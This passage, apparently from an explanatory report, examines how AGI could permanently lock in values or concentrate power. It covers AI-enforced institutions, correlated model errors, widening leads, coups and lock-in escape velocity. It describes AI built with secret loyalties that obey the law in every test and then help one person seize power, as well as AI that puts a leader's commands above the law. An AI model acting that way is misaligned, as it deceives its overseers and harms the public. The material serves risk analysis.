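If an argument kept unsettling the AI systems, the institution could keep them away from it. It could train weaker AI to recognise the argument, forbid philosophical research or, in the extreme, stop all technological and social change. Even incoherent values could survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence. But a society that halted technology too early might never be able to leave Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also warn that resetting and testing minds could do great harm if AI systems matter morally, though this might not deter an unscrupulous ruler.

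### Whether errors of judgment cancel out

Voting among copies protects stored data because a fault in one chip has little to do with a fault in another. But copies of one AI have the same training and blind spots, so an argument that misleads one may mislead them all.

Language models already tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. When the same model answered a question several times, its errors had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the average loss from mistakes by only 0.001. Combining open-weight models from different families worked better, but their errors still had an average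 correlation of about 0.6.

Li and Hai also calculated how far voting can help when errors are correlated. Suppose that each member of a committee is right with probability p, which is more than one half, and that every pair of members has the same error correlation ρ. As the committee grows without limit, the majority's probability of error falls only to

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members who are right 99% of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 0.0013. An infinitely large committee of this kind would make more than four times as many mistakes as the three independent copies in the earlier example.

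More capable AI may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

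These studies measured mistakes about facts, code and job applicants, so they are only indirect evidence about changes in values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also rely on voting only for drift that is effectively random. The institution could define its goal as whatever the original mind would decide, in which case a conclusion that every fresh copy reached would not count as drift. The correlation matters more for systems with long experience. If they all met the same persuasive argument, voting would not help, and supervisors copied from the same original might be persuaded too. Resets are a better safeguard because the institution can compare each system with one that has never heard the argument.

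### Surviving disasters and rivals

Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An institution meant to last longer would have to withstand them better than humanity can now.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a civilisation of AI systems could survive most natural disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because they throw up dust that blocks sunlight for years, which kills plants and the animals that eat them. AI systems could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled, and diseases would not affect them. An asteroid large enough to melt the Earth's surface could still destroy them, but such impacts are extremely rare, and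 future technology could probably deflect the asteroid.

Changes in the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, so the institution would eventually have to move to other stars. Colonies a few light years apart could keep in contact. More distant ones would rely on identical stored copies of the institution's values and on preset procedures for settling any differences when they met.

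Human enemies would be a more immediate threat. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume the institution already has uncontested military and economic power, and that loyal AI does all the work it needs to survive. Nobody could then bring it down by going on strike or refusing orders, so opponents would have to attack it.

One way to stop them would be to assign a loyal AI to watch each person all the time. When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman made their estimate, renting chips with about as much computing power as a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continued for ten years, the yearly cost would be between about $290 and $14,600, and AGI could make society much richer in the meantime.

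They doubt an institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival army, or leaving to settle parts of space it did not control. It could probably let people say what they liked, because hostile ideas would be harmless as long as the AI systems stayed loyal. It could also let people change its policies by voting while making revolution impossible.

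Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's main uncertainty about whether an institution could last is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world but not in a decentralised one. A loyal AI might also fail to understand the plans of a more capable AI it was watching, so the institution would have to keep up with the best technology or ban anyone from building better. Alien civilisations could be as powerful as the institution, but Finnveden and colleagues cite models that put first contact billions of years away.

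### How confident the authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption from outside solid. They are less certain about aligning AI and keeping it aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but concede that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. Even so, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

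They are especially confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they also think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They add that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that such a society is feasible, but they give no figure for how likely anyone is to build one.

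An unknown source of drift matters much more over a trillion years than over a thousand. An institution with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year would have a 99.9% chance of lasting a thousand years, a 37% chance of lasting a million, and practically no chance of lasting a trillion. Even a thousand-year regime would defeat the purpose of people who hope to postpone permanent choices for a few decades or centuries.

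### Stability by default

The discussion so far has assumed that someone builds the institution deliberately. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also suggest that extreme stability might take much less effort, and that the world's values would perhaps stabilise by default. The case for de facto lock-in of values depends heavily on this suggestion, which requires the four conditions described earlier: technological development is complete, people no longer die of old age, AI can be stably aligned with any goal using few resources, and AI systems are equally successful whatever their ultimate goals.

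If there were nothing important left to invent, one major cause of change would disappear. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread, and farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. But Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rapid invention also limits competition, because the practices that give a society an advantage keep changing before they can take over the world. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices would have unlimited time to spread. The end of invention would therefore stabilise existing values only if they could survive that competition.

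People who live for thousands of years can still change their minds, even though an end to ageing would stop new generations from replacing old ones. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves list social pressure, new information and new arguments among the reasons human values change, and none of these depends on anyone dying.

The condition about alignment is harder to meet if lock-in happens without anyone deciding on it than if someone plans it. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to align its AI because it could ban cheaper systems that were not aligned. Without such an institution, companies and countries would be competing, and alignment would have to be cheap enough that paying for it put no one at a disadvantage.

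The last condition is the least secure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that once alignment is solved, values will constrain what AI systems do much less than they constrain people. An AI that worked for monks might then be as good at business as one that worked for bankers. But groups with equally capable AI could still grow at different rates, because values also affect how much a group chooses to invest. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one reinvests enough to grow by 2% a year while the other spends more on the present and grows by 1%. After 500 years, the first will be about 138 times as rich as the second. A group that cared about the distant future could save now and spend later, but one that cared mostly about the present would not want to. The slower group could keep its place only if its territory were easy to defend or if others agreed not to take it.

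Advances in AI could help bring about the first three conditions together, so all four are more likely to coincide than if they were unrelated. Still, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer the idea as a possibility without arguing for it at length. The evidence that values could stabilise by default is much weaker than the evidence that a determined and dominant group could stabilise them.

A more general reason to expect stability eventually is that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a state it cannot leave will almost certainly enter one in the end. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, for example, the chance of having entered such a state reaches 63% after a thousand years. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) similarly argues that societies that oppose lock-in keep getting new chances to change their minds, while even a few years under a society that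 favours it could be enough. This argument does not depend on fast AI progress or any particular date, but it assumes that inescapable states exist and that society never brings the yearly chance close to zero.

### Other routes to permanence

An AGI-enforced constitution is the most deliberate of the mechanisms MacAskill lists that could make early choices last, and it would not require a world government. A single country could set one up within its own borders, and it could last as long as the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also have AGI enforce a treaty between them, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the treaty could continue indefinitely even if both came to regret it.

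Other mechanisms depend on choices that people might make for private reasons, such as to live indefinitely or to select the preferences of the beings they create, including their children. MacAskill thinks citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support their leader sincerely, because someone would have designed them to. A ruler with such citizens would not need the surveillance whose cost Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tried to estimate.

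People might also become able to edit their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. MacAskill expects social pressure to lead people who are not extremists to alter themselves too, for example by adopting a permanent horror of views their community condemns. Some preferences would be self-preserving, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire. These changes would matter most for the long-run future if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

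The last mechanism is settling star systems that are easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this could begin surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Auctioning the stars, instead of letting settlers keep whatever they reached first, would favour the richest groups. Even a carefully designed rule for dividing the stars could have bad results that nobody could correct later.

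The evidence for this last mechanism is mostly theoretical. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody found a better way to attack, and nobody knows which side the most advanced weapons will favour.

### Alignment and moral agreement

Every version of the AI-run institution depends on alignment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think its builders would face only a simple version of the alignment problem, which people could probably solve given enough time and investment. The builders would need to align AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence, and they could accept systems whose values were close to their own. Founders might prefer an AI that mostly shared their values to a long line of human successors who each changed those values a little.

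Fast development leaves less time to solve alignment. If companies deploy AGI widely before anyone has solved it, there may be no chance to do so afterwards. Speed could therefore make it harder for people to lock in their own values, but only by making it more likely that misaligned AI takes control. Experiments can test how well developers can train values into AI today.

People might also come to agree about ethics if they thought about it long enough. This could happen if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, and careful thinkers tend to discover them. It might also happen through "Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds", the idea that agents who reason alike in distant parts of the universe have grounds to benefit one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if people did come to agree, it would not be feasible to stabilise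 many different sets of values in institutions that pursued philosophy seriously. Their claim would then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some questions.

The rulers most likely to lock in bad values may also be the least likely to reflect on them. MacAskill points out that a dictator never has to face people with opposing arguments. Moral convergence would make lock-in less worrying where open debate survived, but would offer little protection against someone who suppressed debate or had already made their own beliefs unshakeable.

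### Decay from within

Hanson doubts that shared values are as easy to maintain as this analysis implies. His *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) responds to an earlier proposal by Carl Shulman for groups of brain emulations loyal to a common aim. Each member would work briefly, and then a fresh copy of the same saved mind would replace it, as in the later resets.

Hanson made two main objections. First, values may be inseparable from the rest of a large mind, so parts that adapt to different local conditions may also develop different values. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Second, frequent replacement would slow innovation. Copies that specialise learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. The copy that is best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist.

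The analysis by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman holds up better against the first objection than Shulman's earlier proposal does, because it allows for values that are mixed up with the rest of a system and adds supervision and testing. This approach would still be inefficient. A dominant institution could tolerate that, but one with strong rivals would fall behind any that let their systems specialise.

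In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggested that a world government might decay for the same reasons software does. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, its parts become more dependent on one another and each further change becomes harder. Reorganising the program helps for a while, but users almost always end up replacing large systems. Legal systems seem to become tangled in a similar way, although the emperor Justinian simplified Roman law.

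Digital error correction doesn't prevent this kind of decay, because a program can be badly organised even when every bit is exactly as its programmers left it. An institution could avoid the decay by not changing, if its surroundings also stopped changing. One that wanted to keep growing would have to rebuild itself now and then, and each rebuilding could shift its goals. Hanson asked whether a simple design with few connections between its parts would be enough to prevent decay, and left the question open.

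Hanson used to fear that a world government might rot, destroy civilisation, or forbid people to settle the universe. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admitted that he had missed the most worrying scenario, a world government that is competent but has bad values.

### Competition between societies

Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weakest points in his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. He thinks advanced technology could remove most of what has kept societies changing, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor people. Governments might also lose interest in change once they had made most of the improvements available. But technology would not obviously stop one society from attacking another, and this threat could keep every government changing.

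Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might not prevent lock-in. One power could gain an overwhelming lead, the major powers could agree to divide the galaxy, or space settlements could be easy to defend. He is far from confident about any of this. He also thinks most of his argument would hold even without lock-in, because this century could still determine how the world passes from human control to something very different.

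In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson is more sceptical about the first of these reasons. He doubts that a single AI or organisation could improve suddenly enough to overtake everyone else, and sees no other plausible way for one power to impose its values everywhere. He argues that even a power that did so would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a good objection to the word "forever", but a billion years of rule by one group would still be lock-in by any definition used here.

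Continued competition might not keep the future open, either. Karnofsky considers a world in which the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital beings gradually fill the galaxy. Nobody would control such a world, but its long-run character would be fairly predictable. Assadi calls this kind of outcome an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In one extreme version, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete.

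Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose an evolutionary future is certain if none of them arises, and each has a 50% chance of arising if the ones before it do not. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 12.5%. For it to fall below 1%, each would need a chance of nearly 80% instead of 50%.

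A world government could also become the dominant institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. If defenders had a strong advantage, ownership of the stars could become permanent. Coordination might leave more room for later changes if the powers involved agreed to preserve it. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that any one group will choose the values of the distant future, but it doesn't give much reason to expect that people will still be able to choose them later. Whether a single group could escape competition altogether depends on how it would gain the dominance that the feasibility analysis assumes.

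## How a temporary lead could become lasting control

An institution that is meant to last indefinitely must first become stronger than everyone who might oppose it, and no state or company is close to that today. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1% of it. In the usual account of how AI could change this, a country or company with a small lead pulls away from its rivals, a few people take control of it, and they use each period in power to secure the next. Faster AI progress would help with some of these steps more than others.

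### When a lead of six months widens

Suppose two rivals follow the same path of growth and one is six months ahead. The follower is always where the leader was six months earlier, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's equals the factor by which the leader grew over the past six months. If both double the capability of their AI every year, that ratio stays at 2^0.5, or about 1.41, for as long as the doubling continues.

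Progress might instead accelerate, because better AI does more of the research. A simple equation for this is dA/dt = A², where A measures capability and t is time in years. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The solution is

A = 1/(T − t),

where T is the date at which A would become infinite. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying at some point before T. The follower would reach its own limit six months after the leader, so the ratio between them is

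(T + 0.5 − t)/(T − t) = 1 + 0.5/(T − t).

| Time left before the leader's limit | Time the leader needs for its next doubling | Ratio of leader to follower |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 |
| 18 days | 9 days | 11 |

The follower is six months behind in every row. Cotra's warning that a few months' lead could become a huge gap in ability relies on the same mathematics. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill applies this reasoning to countries. He expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, even if that country or alliance starts only slightly ahead.

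Accelerating growth widens the ratio between rivals over time, while growth at a constant rate, however fast, does not. If both rivals doubled every month, a six-month lead would give a constant ratio of 64, which might well be enough to dominate. Under the accelerating equation, the ratio is only 1.5 with a year to go, and most of the widening happens in the last few months. Rivals and regulators who judged the danger by the size of the gap would have little warning.

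The same mathematics could apply to whole economies. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considered whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output. If economic growth kept accelerating after AGI, an initial lead would keep widening, and the leader could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

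To go from a quarter of world output to 99%, however, the country would have to raise the ratio of its output to everyone else's combined by a factor of 297. In the equation above, a six-month lead produces a relative gain of that size only about 15 hours before the limit, when no real economy would still be following the equation. The country would therefore need a longer head start or some other advantage, such as control of resources in space. It would also start out smaller than the rest of the world combined, so if the other countries traded freely and shared their technology, they might pull ahead instead.

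### What could close the gap

The equation leaves out the possibility that the two rivals learn from each other. In practice, followers read published research, hire the leader's staff and study its products. But to hold the ratio at 2, a follower would have to copy faster and faster. If it was six months behind when the limit was six months away, it would have to be only 18 days behind when the limit was 18 days away.

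A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, predicts that rivals would find it harder to copy the leader's AI. Once AI systems did all the research, no human employees would know the important secrets, so none could leak them or spy for a rival. The commenter also expects cyberattacks to fail more often against whoever is further along in AI development. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months.

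Theft could erase a lead at once, because a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, argued that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

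Christiano and the commenter could both be right, at different times. A leader's AI might eventually make theft almost impossible, but a thief who succeeded before then would be nearly level with the leader. The thief would still need enough chips to run and improve the stolen model. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects whoever has both the best algorithms and the most chips to win a software-driven explosion.

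Slowing returns would shrink a leader's relative lead even if followers copied nothing. If each rival's capability grew by the same amount every year and the follower started six months late, the leader would be twice as capable as the follower after its first year, but only about 5% ahead after ten years. Forethought estimates a 50% chance that software progress accelerates by itself. Ignoring copying and theft, this is therefore also a rough estimate of the chance that a lead in software would widen rather than shrink once AI did the research.

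Progress also has a limit. Forethought estimates, with wide uncertainty, that better software could multiply the effective computing power behind AI by about 10^12 before reaching physical limits. Better chips might multiply it by another 10^6, and building more of them on Earth by another 10^5. The fastest pace Forethought considers conceivable is one doubling a day, about a hundred times the recent rate. At that pace, a leader would exhaust the software gains in about forty days. A rival six months behind would reach the same limit six months later, and if neither could go further, they would be equal again.

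A lead in software might therefore be enormous but temporary. Its long-term effect would depend on what the leader did in the months before its rivals caught up. The leader might disable their computers, build weapons they could not match, or start work on the chip factories needed for the next stage.

Forethought also describes a "bumpy" scenario, in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. Further progress has to wait for better chips and new factories, and starts somewhat slowly. Meanwhile, followers would have time to catch up in software.

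The slower routes would also involve more countries. An explosion based on software alone would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI computing power is located, and a single company might end up with the power. If progress also required new chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence through their parts of the supply chain. If it required a huge expansion of industry, China and the Gulf states could play a large role, and Forethought expects power to be most widely spread in that case. The software route is the fastest and would concentrate power most, partly because it needs the fewest people to cooperate.

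Rivals might also try to stop the leader. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use military force to stop one from pulling ahead, and the LessWrong commenter assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a very strong trade embargo. These are large assumptions, because governments would have a reason to act while they still could if they believed the gap was about to widen beyond recovery. An attack might prevent lock-in, or it might start a war that destroyed far more than it saved.

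### From a leading country to a few people

A country that outgrew all the others could still be a democracy whose voters replaced its leaders every few years. To control that country, a small group would first have to escape the people who normally restrain it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) identified three risk factors for coups, all involving AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

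One risk factor is AI that is loyal to an individual leader. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition with other countries could rush them into adopting these weapons without enough safeguards. A powerful head of state could then push for military AI that puts his or her commands above the law. A leader might not need the army. Loyal AI in the civil service could run surveillance, censorship and propaganda and help target opponents, until the leader could stay in office illegally without much risk.

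After an ordinary coup, the new ruler depends on the officers who carried it out, and any of them might lead the next one. AI could change this as well, because the ruler could replace even loyal supporters with machines. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes the trade-off that dictators face today. Capable subordinates are dangerous, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to seize power, so dictators tend to choose loyal people over talented ones. This leads to bad decisions and a state that copes poorly with crises.

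Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could offer dictators two ways to reduce the danger from their own officials. It could monitor officials more closely, for example by flagging a sudden change in someone's spending without relying on informants with their own interests, or it could replace the officials altogether. The title of Gunitsky's article suggests that this will be harder than dictators hope, and the article opens with a fable by Stanisław Lem about a robot king who kills everyone he distrusts and merges himself with his capital, only for his own dreams to conspire against him. A dictator would have to be sure that the AI was loyal, which is the alignment problem again. A loyal AI could give the dictator subordinates who were both talented and safe, which would remove one old source of weakness in dictatorships.

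Secret loyalty is the risk factor that outsiders would find hardest to notice. A military robot could be built to obey the law in every test, then help one person seize power once it is deployed. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of this, especially those who have already replaced their employees with AI that is loyal to them. A chief executive could order this workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and no human employee would be there to object. Because a few compromised systems can supply a whole workforce, the plot would need far fewer conspirators than one that relied on human spies.

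The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If only a few officials or executives had AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks, they could use it to gain more power until they could stage a coup. Their opponents might have legal authority over them but no comparable AI.

Speed matters most for exclusive access. A group that is months ahead has sole use of its newest abilities until others catch up, and those abilities are more valuable when progress is fast. Loyalty to a leader depends more on who decides what the government's AI must obey, and a legislature could get that wrong at any pace of development. Auditors can look for secret loyalties in any model, but they would have less time to examine each one if companies replaced their models every few weeks. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards, including audits and wider access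 to the best systems, partly to deal with this shortage of time.

Power could also end up with a few people without a coup, and perhaps without anyone breaking a law. In an interview with Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar described extreme power concentration as a small group gaining de facto control over global political and economic decisions, and said this could happen gradually as well as through deliberate seizures. Hadshar's summary of the 80,000 Hours guide, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, lists automation as one cause, since it lets small groups command large AI workforces.

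### Lock-in escape velocity

Seizing power for ten years is much easier than holding it for a million. MacAskill's idea of "lock-in escape velocity" is meant to explain how the first could lead to the second. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. During those years they find ways to make the next 20 very likely, then do the same during those 20 for the next 40. They never need a plan for permanent rule, as long as each period gives them enough time to prepare for a longer one.

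The name comes from rocketry, where an object that moves fast enough never falls back. Whether a regime could do the same depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later period. The chance of surviving every period is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which settles at about 81%. If the risk is 10% in every period, the chance of survival keeps shrinking towards zero. The table also includes a regime that faces a constant 10% risk per decade and so gains nothing from experience.

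| Periods survived | Years in power | Risk halves each period | Risk stays at 10% per period | Risk stays at 10% per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 83% | 73% | 48% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 81% | 48% | about 1 in 650,000 |
| 10 | 10,230 | 81% | 35% | practically zero |

Power has a real chance of lasting forever only if the risks of losing it in each period add up to a finite total. A falling risk isn't enough if it falls too slowly. If the risk were 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on, always 10% divided by the period's number, the chance of keeping power would still approach zero.

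In the middle case, a regime faces a constant 10% risk per period. It fails to reach escape velocity, but it has almost an even chance of lasting more than a thousand years, because the periods keep getting longer and so the risk per year falls. For anyone who hopes to make the important choices within the next few centuries, such a regime is almost as worrying as a permanent one.

The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that periods double in length and on the risk at the start. If the risk began at 50% and then halved each period, the chance of lasting forever would be about 29%. The risk could also rise before it fell, if a new regime's early years coincided with the worst of the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring. If the risk went from 10% in the first period to 20% in the second and halved each period after that, the chance of lasting forever would be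 about 59%.

Rulers' risk of losing power may fall over time, because while in power they could install surveillance, remove rivals and automate the army. MacAskill points out that superintelligent advisers could also tell them exactly how to stay in power. But it doesn't follow that the risk would halve each period, or fall by any other definite amount. Members of a ruling group may turn against each other, and a measure that removes one danger can create another. For example, central control can stop rebels but make a single cyberattack more damaging.

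MacAskill also accepts that a world dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on what to do with it, so that several futures would remain possible. He doesn't expect this often, since he thinks the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He also notes that a group could start by securing only its own position and make particular laws permanent later, so the early stages might not look like an attempt to settle the future.

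The process can work for ideas as well as for rulers. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have started it. Their constitution has helped liberal values survive in recognisable form for more than 250 years. If the United States builds superintelligence first, and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have shaped the distant future although they knew nothing about AI. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology that makes an arrangement permanent.

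This example depends on who wins a race that the founders could not influence, so it illustrates good luck as much as growing security. But it also shows that a group can gain from lock-in technology if it is still strong when the technology arrives. A regime that took power five years before someone built reliable AI enforcers would need to survive only those five years by ordinary means.

Rapid progress shortens that wait, but its overall effect is less clear. If a century of technology arrived in a decade, rulers would have many more tools in their first ten years, but would also face many more surprises. If threats and defences sped up equally, a regime would reach safety or collapse sooner, but the odds of each would stay the same. Speed helps the ruler if AI does the work of staying in power while opponents still have to organise strikes and elections at human pace, but opponents benefit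 if new weapons spread faster than the means of controlling them.

### What the probability estimates mean

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem.

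After accounting for those conditions, someone who thought superintelligence this century was 90% likely, and that alignment would then have a 60% chance of being solved, would put the overall probability at about 12%. Much of the remaining probability consists of futures in which alignment fails and AI itself may take control.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that a democratic head of government allies with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader takes control add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see that the company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

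That reason is sensible, but it depends on timing. In Cotra's scenario, the company's AI improves so quickly that the government comes to rely on it for defence. In the accelerating equation, a company with a six-month lead goes from twice as capable as its nearest rival to eleven times as capable in less than six months. A government that needed a year to recognise the problem and act would be too late. Very fast progress could therefore shift some of the risk from presidents to chief executives. Slower progress would give governments more time to take control of the companies, for good or bad purposes.

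The 23% comes partly from gut estimates and partly from a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges around the figures. Breaking a judgment into parts can reveal contradictions and show where people disagree, but it adds no new evidence, and errors in the parts can multiply. Suppose a seizure of power requires four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all four succeed is about 6%. If the true chance is 70% for each step, the total is 24%, about four times as high.

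The estimates are more useful for comparing routes than for predicting how often the outcome would occur. Readers can examine the reason nonplus gives for claiming that governments are better placed than companies to seize control, but they can't check the 23% against past cases because no society has yet built superintelligence.

Other estimates differ widely, partly because they cover different outcomes. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a single-author LessWrong post, gave more than a 50% chance that the current path leads to stable autocracy by default. It also described a simulation in which the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The author expected the post to be wrong in specific ways and asked for criticism of the model. A stable autocracy might have thousands of people in its ruling party, so this estimate and the 23% could both be reasonable.

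In the interview with Patel, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows current progress. This estimate is about what AI will be able to do, not how likely a few people are to use that ability to take power. Christiano also worried that humans would be unable to control such AI at all.

MacAskill's estimate, that the variance of the future's value will fall by about a third this century, is the broadest. Variance measures how far possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, and each is equally likely now. If there were a one-in-three chance that the coming decades would settle the matter completely, and the odds otherwise stayed the same, the expected variance would fall by a third. The same fall would result if complete lock-in were impossible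 but events were certain to move the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other.

A reduction of one third is therefore not a one-in-three chance of lock-in, and the figure also covers extinction and disempowerment by AI. MacAskill offers it as his own view and does not derive it. To show that the necessary technology may arrive in time, he cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% probability by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

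None of these estimates would count every loss of human control, either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of influence that could end with no small group in charge, so it would not count toward the 23%, although it would be part of MacAskill's third.

None of the estimates isolates the effect of speed. That would require two estimates of the probability of the same outcome, one for fast development and one for slow development that eventually reached the same level of capability. The 23% is a single figure that covers superintelligence arriving in 2030 as well as in 2095. Someone who thought fast and slow development equally likely could arrive at 23% by assigning a 40% risk to the fast case and 6% to the slow one, or 23% to both. Christiano's figure assumes that nobody slows down, and there is no matching estimate for a world in which people do.

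## Models of when to proceed and when to wait

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much fast AI development adds to the risk of lock-in, but researchers can still calculate how much it would have to add before slower development became the better choice. Economists have studied decisions of this kind since the 1970s, usually about the natural environment, and Nick Bostrom has used related models to ask when people should want superintelligence.

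### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on wild land when nobody knows how much people will later value it. The owner can wait and build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher showed that if waiting will bring information, a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify building now, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry (1974) reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the "irreversibility effect". People who treat the average of each uncertain benefit as if it were certain will make too many irreversible choices.

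An invented example shows how this applies to values. A society has a 60% chance of holding the right values. Committing to them permanently is worth 100 if they are right and −100 if they are wrong, so committing today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average. The society could instead develop AI fast, find out whether its values are right, and commit only if they are. That would be worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, less 5% for the delay, or 57.

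This plan is separation, and it works only if fast development doesn't settle the matter first. Let L be the probability that it does. The society then keeps whatever values it started with, which are worth 20 on average, so the plan as a whole is worth

57 × (1 − L) + 20 × L = 57 − 37L.

If slower development removed the risk of accidental lock-in, but delaying everything reduced the value by a fifth, the slower path would be worth 0.8 × 60 = 48. It would be the better choice if L exceeded about 24%.

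Slow development would probably also carry some risk that values become permanent by accident. If that risk is 10%, the slower path is worth 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 16 = 44.8, where 16 is the value of that accidental outcome after the delay (0.8 × 20). The threshold for L then rises to about 33%.

| Risk of lock-in on the slow path | Value of the slow path | Risk on the fast path above which slow is better |
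|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 24% |
| 10% | 44.8 | 33% |
| 25% | 40 | 46% |
| 50% | 32 | 68% |

People who agree on every other number in this example can still disagree about separation if they estimate these two probabilities differently. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen at any pace of AI development, so it raises both risks and gives little reason to slow down. Cotra's scenario of an unbeatable company requires very fast progress, so it mainly raises the risk on the fast path.

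The thresholds also depend on how bad the wrong values would be. If making them permanent were worth −500 instead of −100, accidental lock-in would be worth −140 on average, and a slow path with no risk would be better once L exceeded about 5%. Someone who fears a permanent tyranny can therefore reject separation even if they think it will probably work.

### A launch now or never

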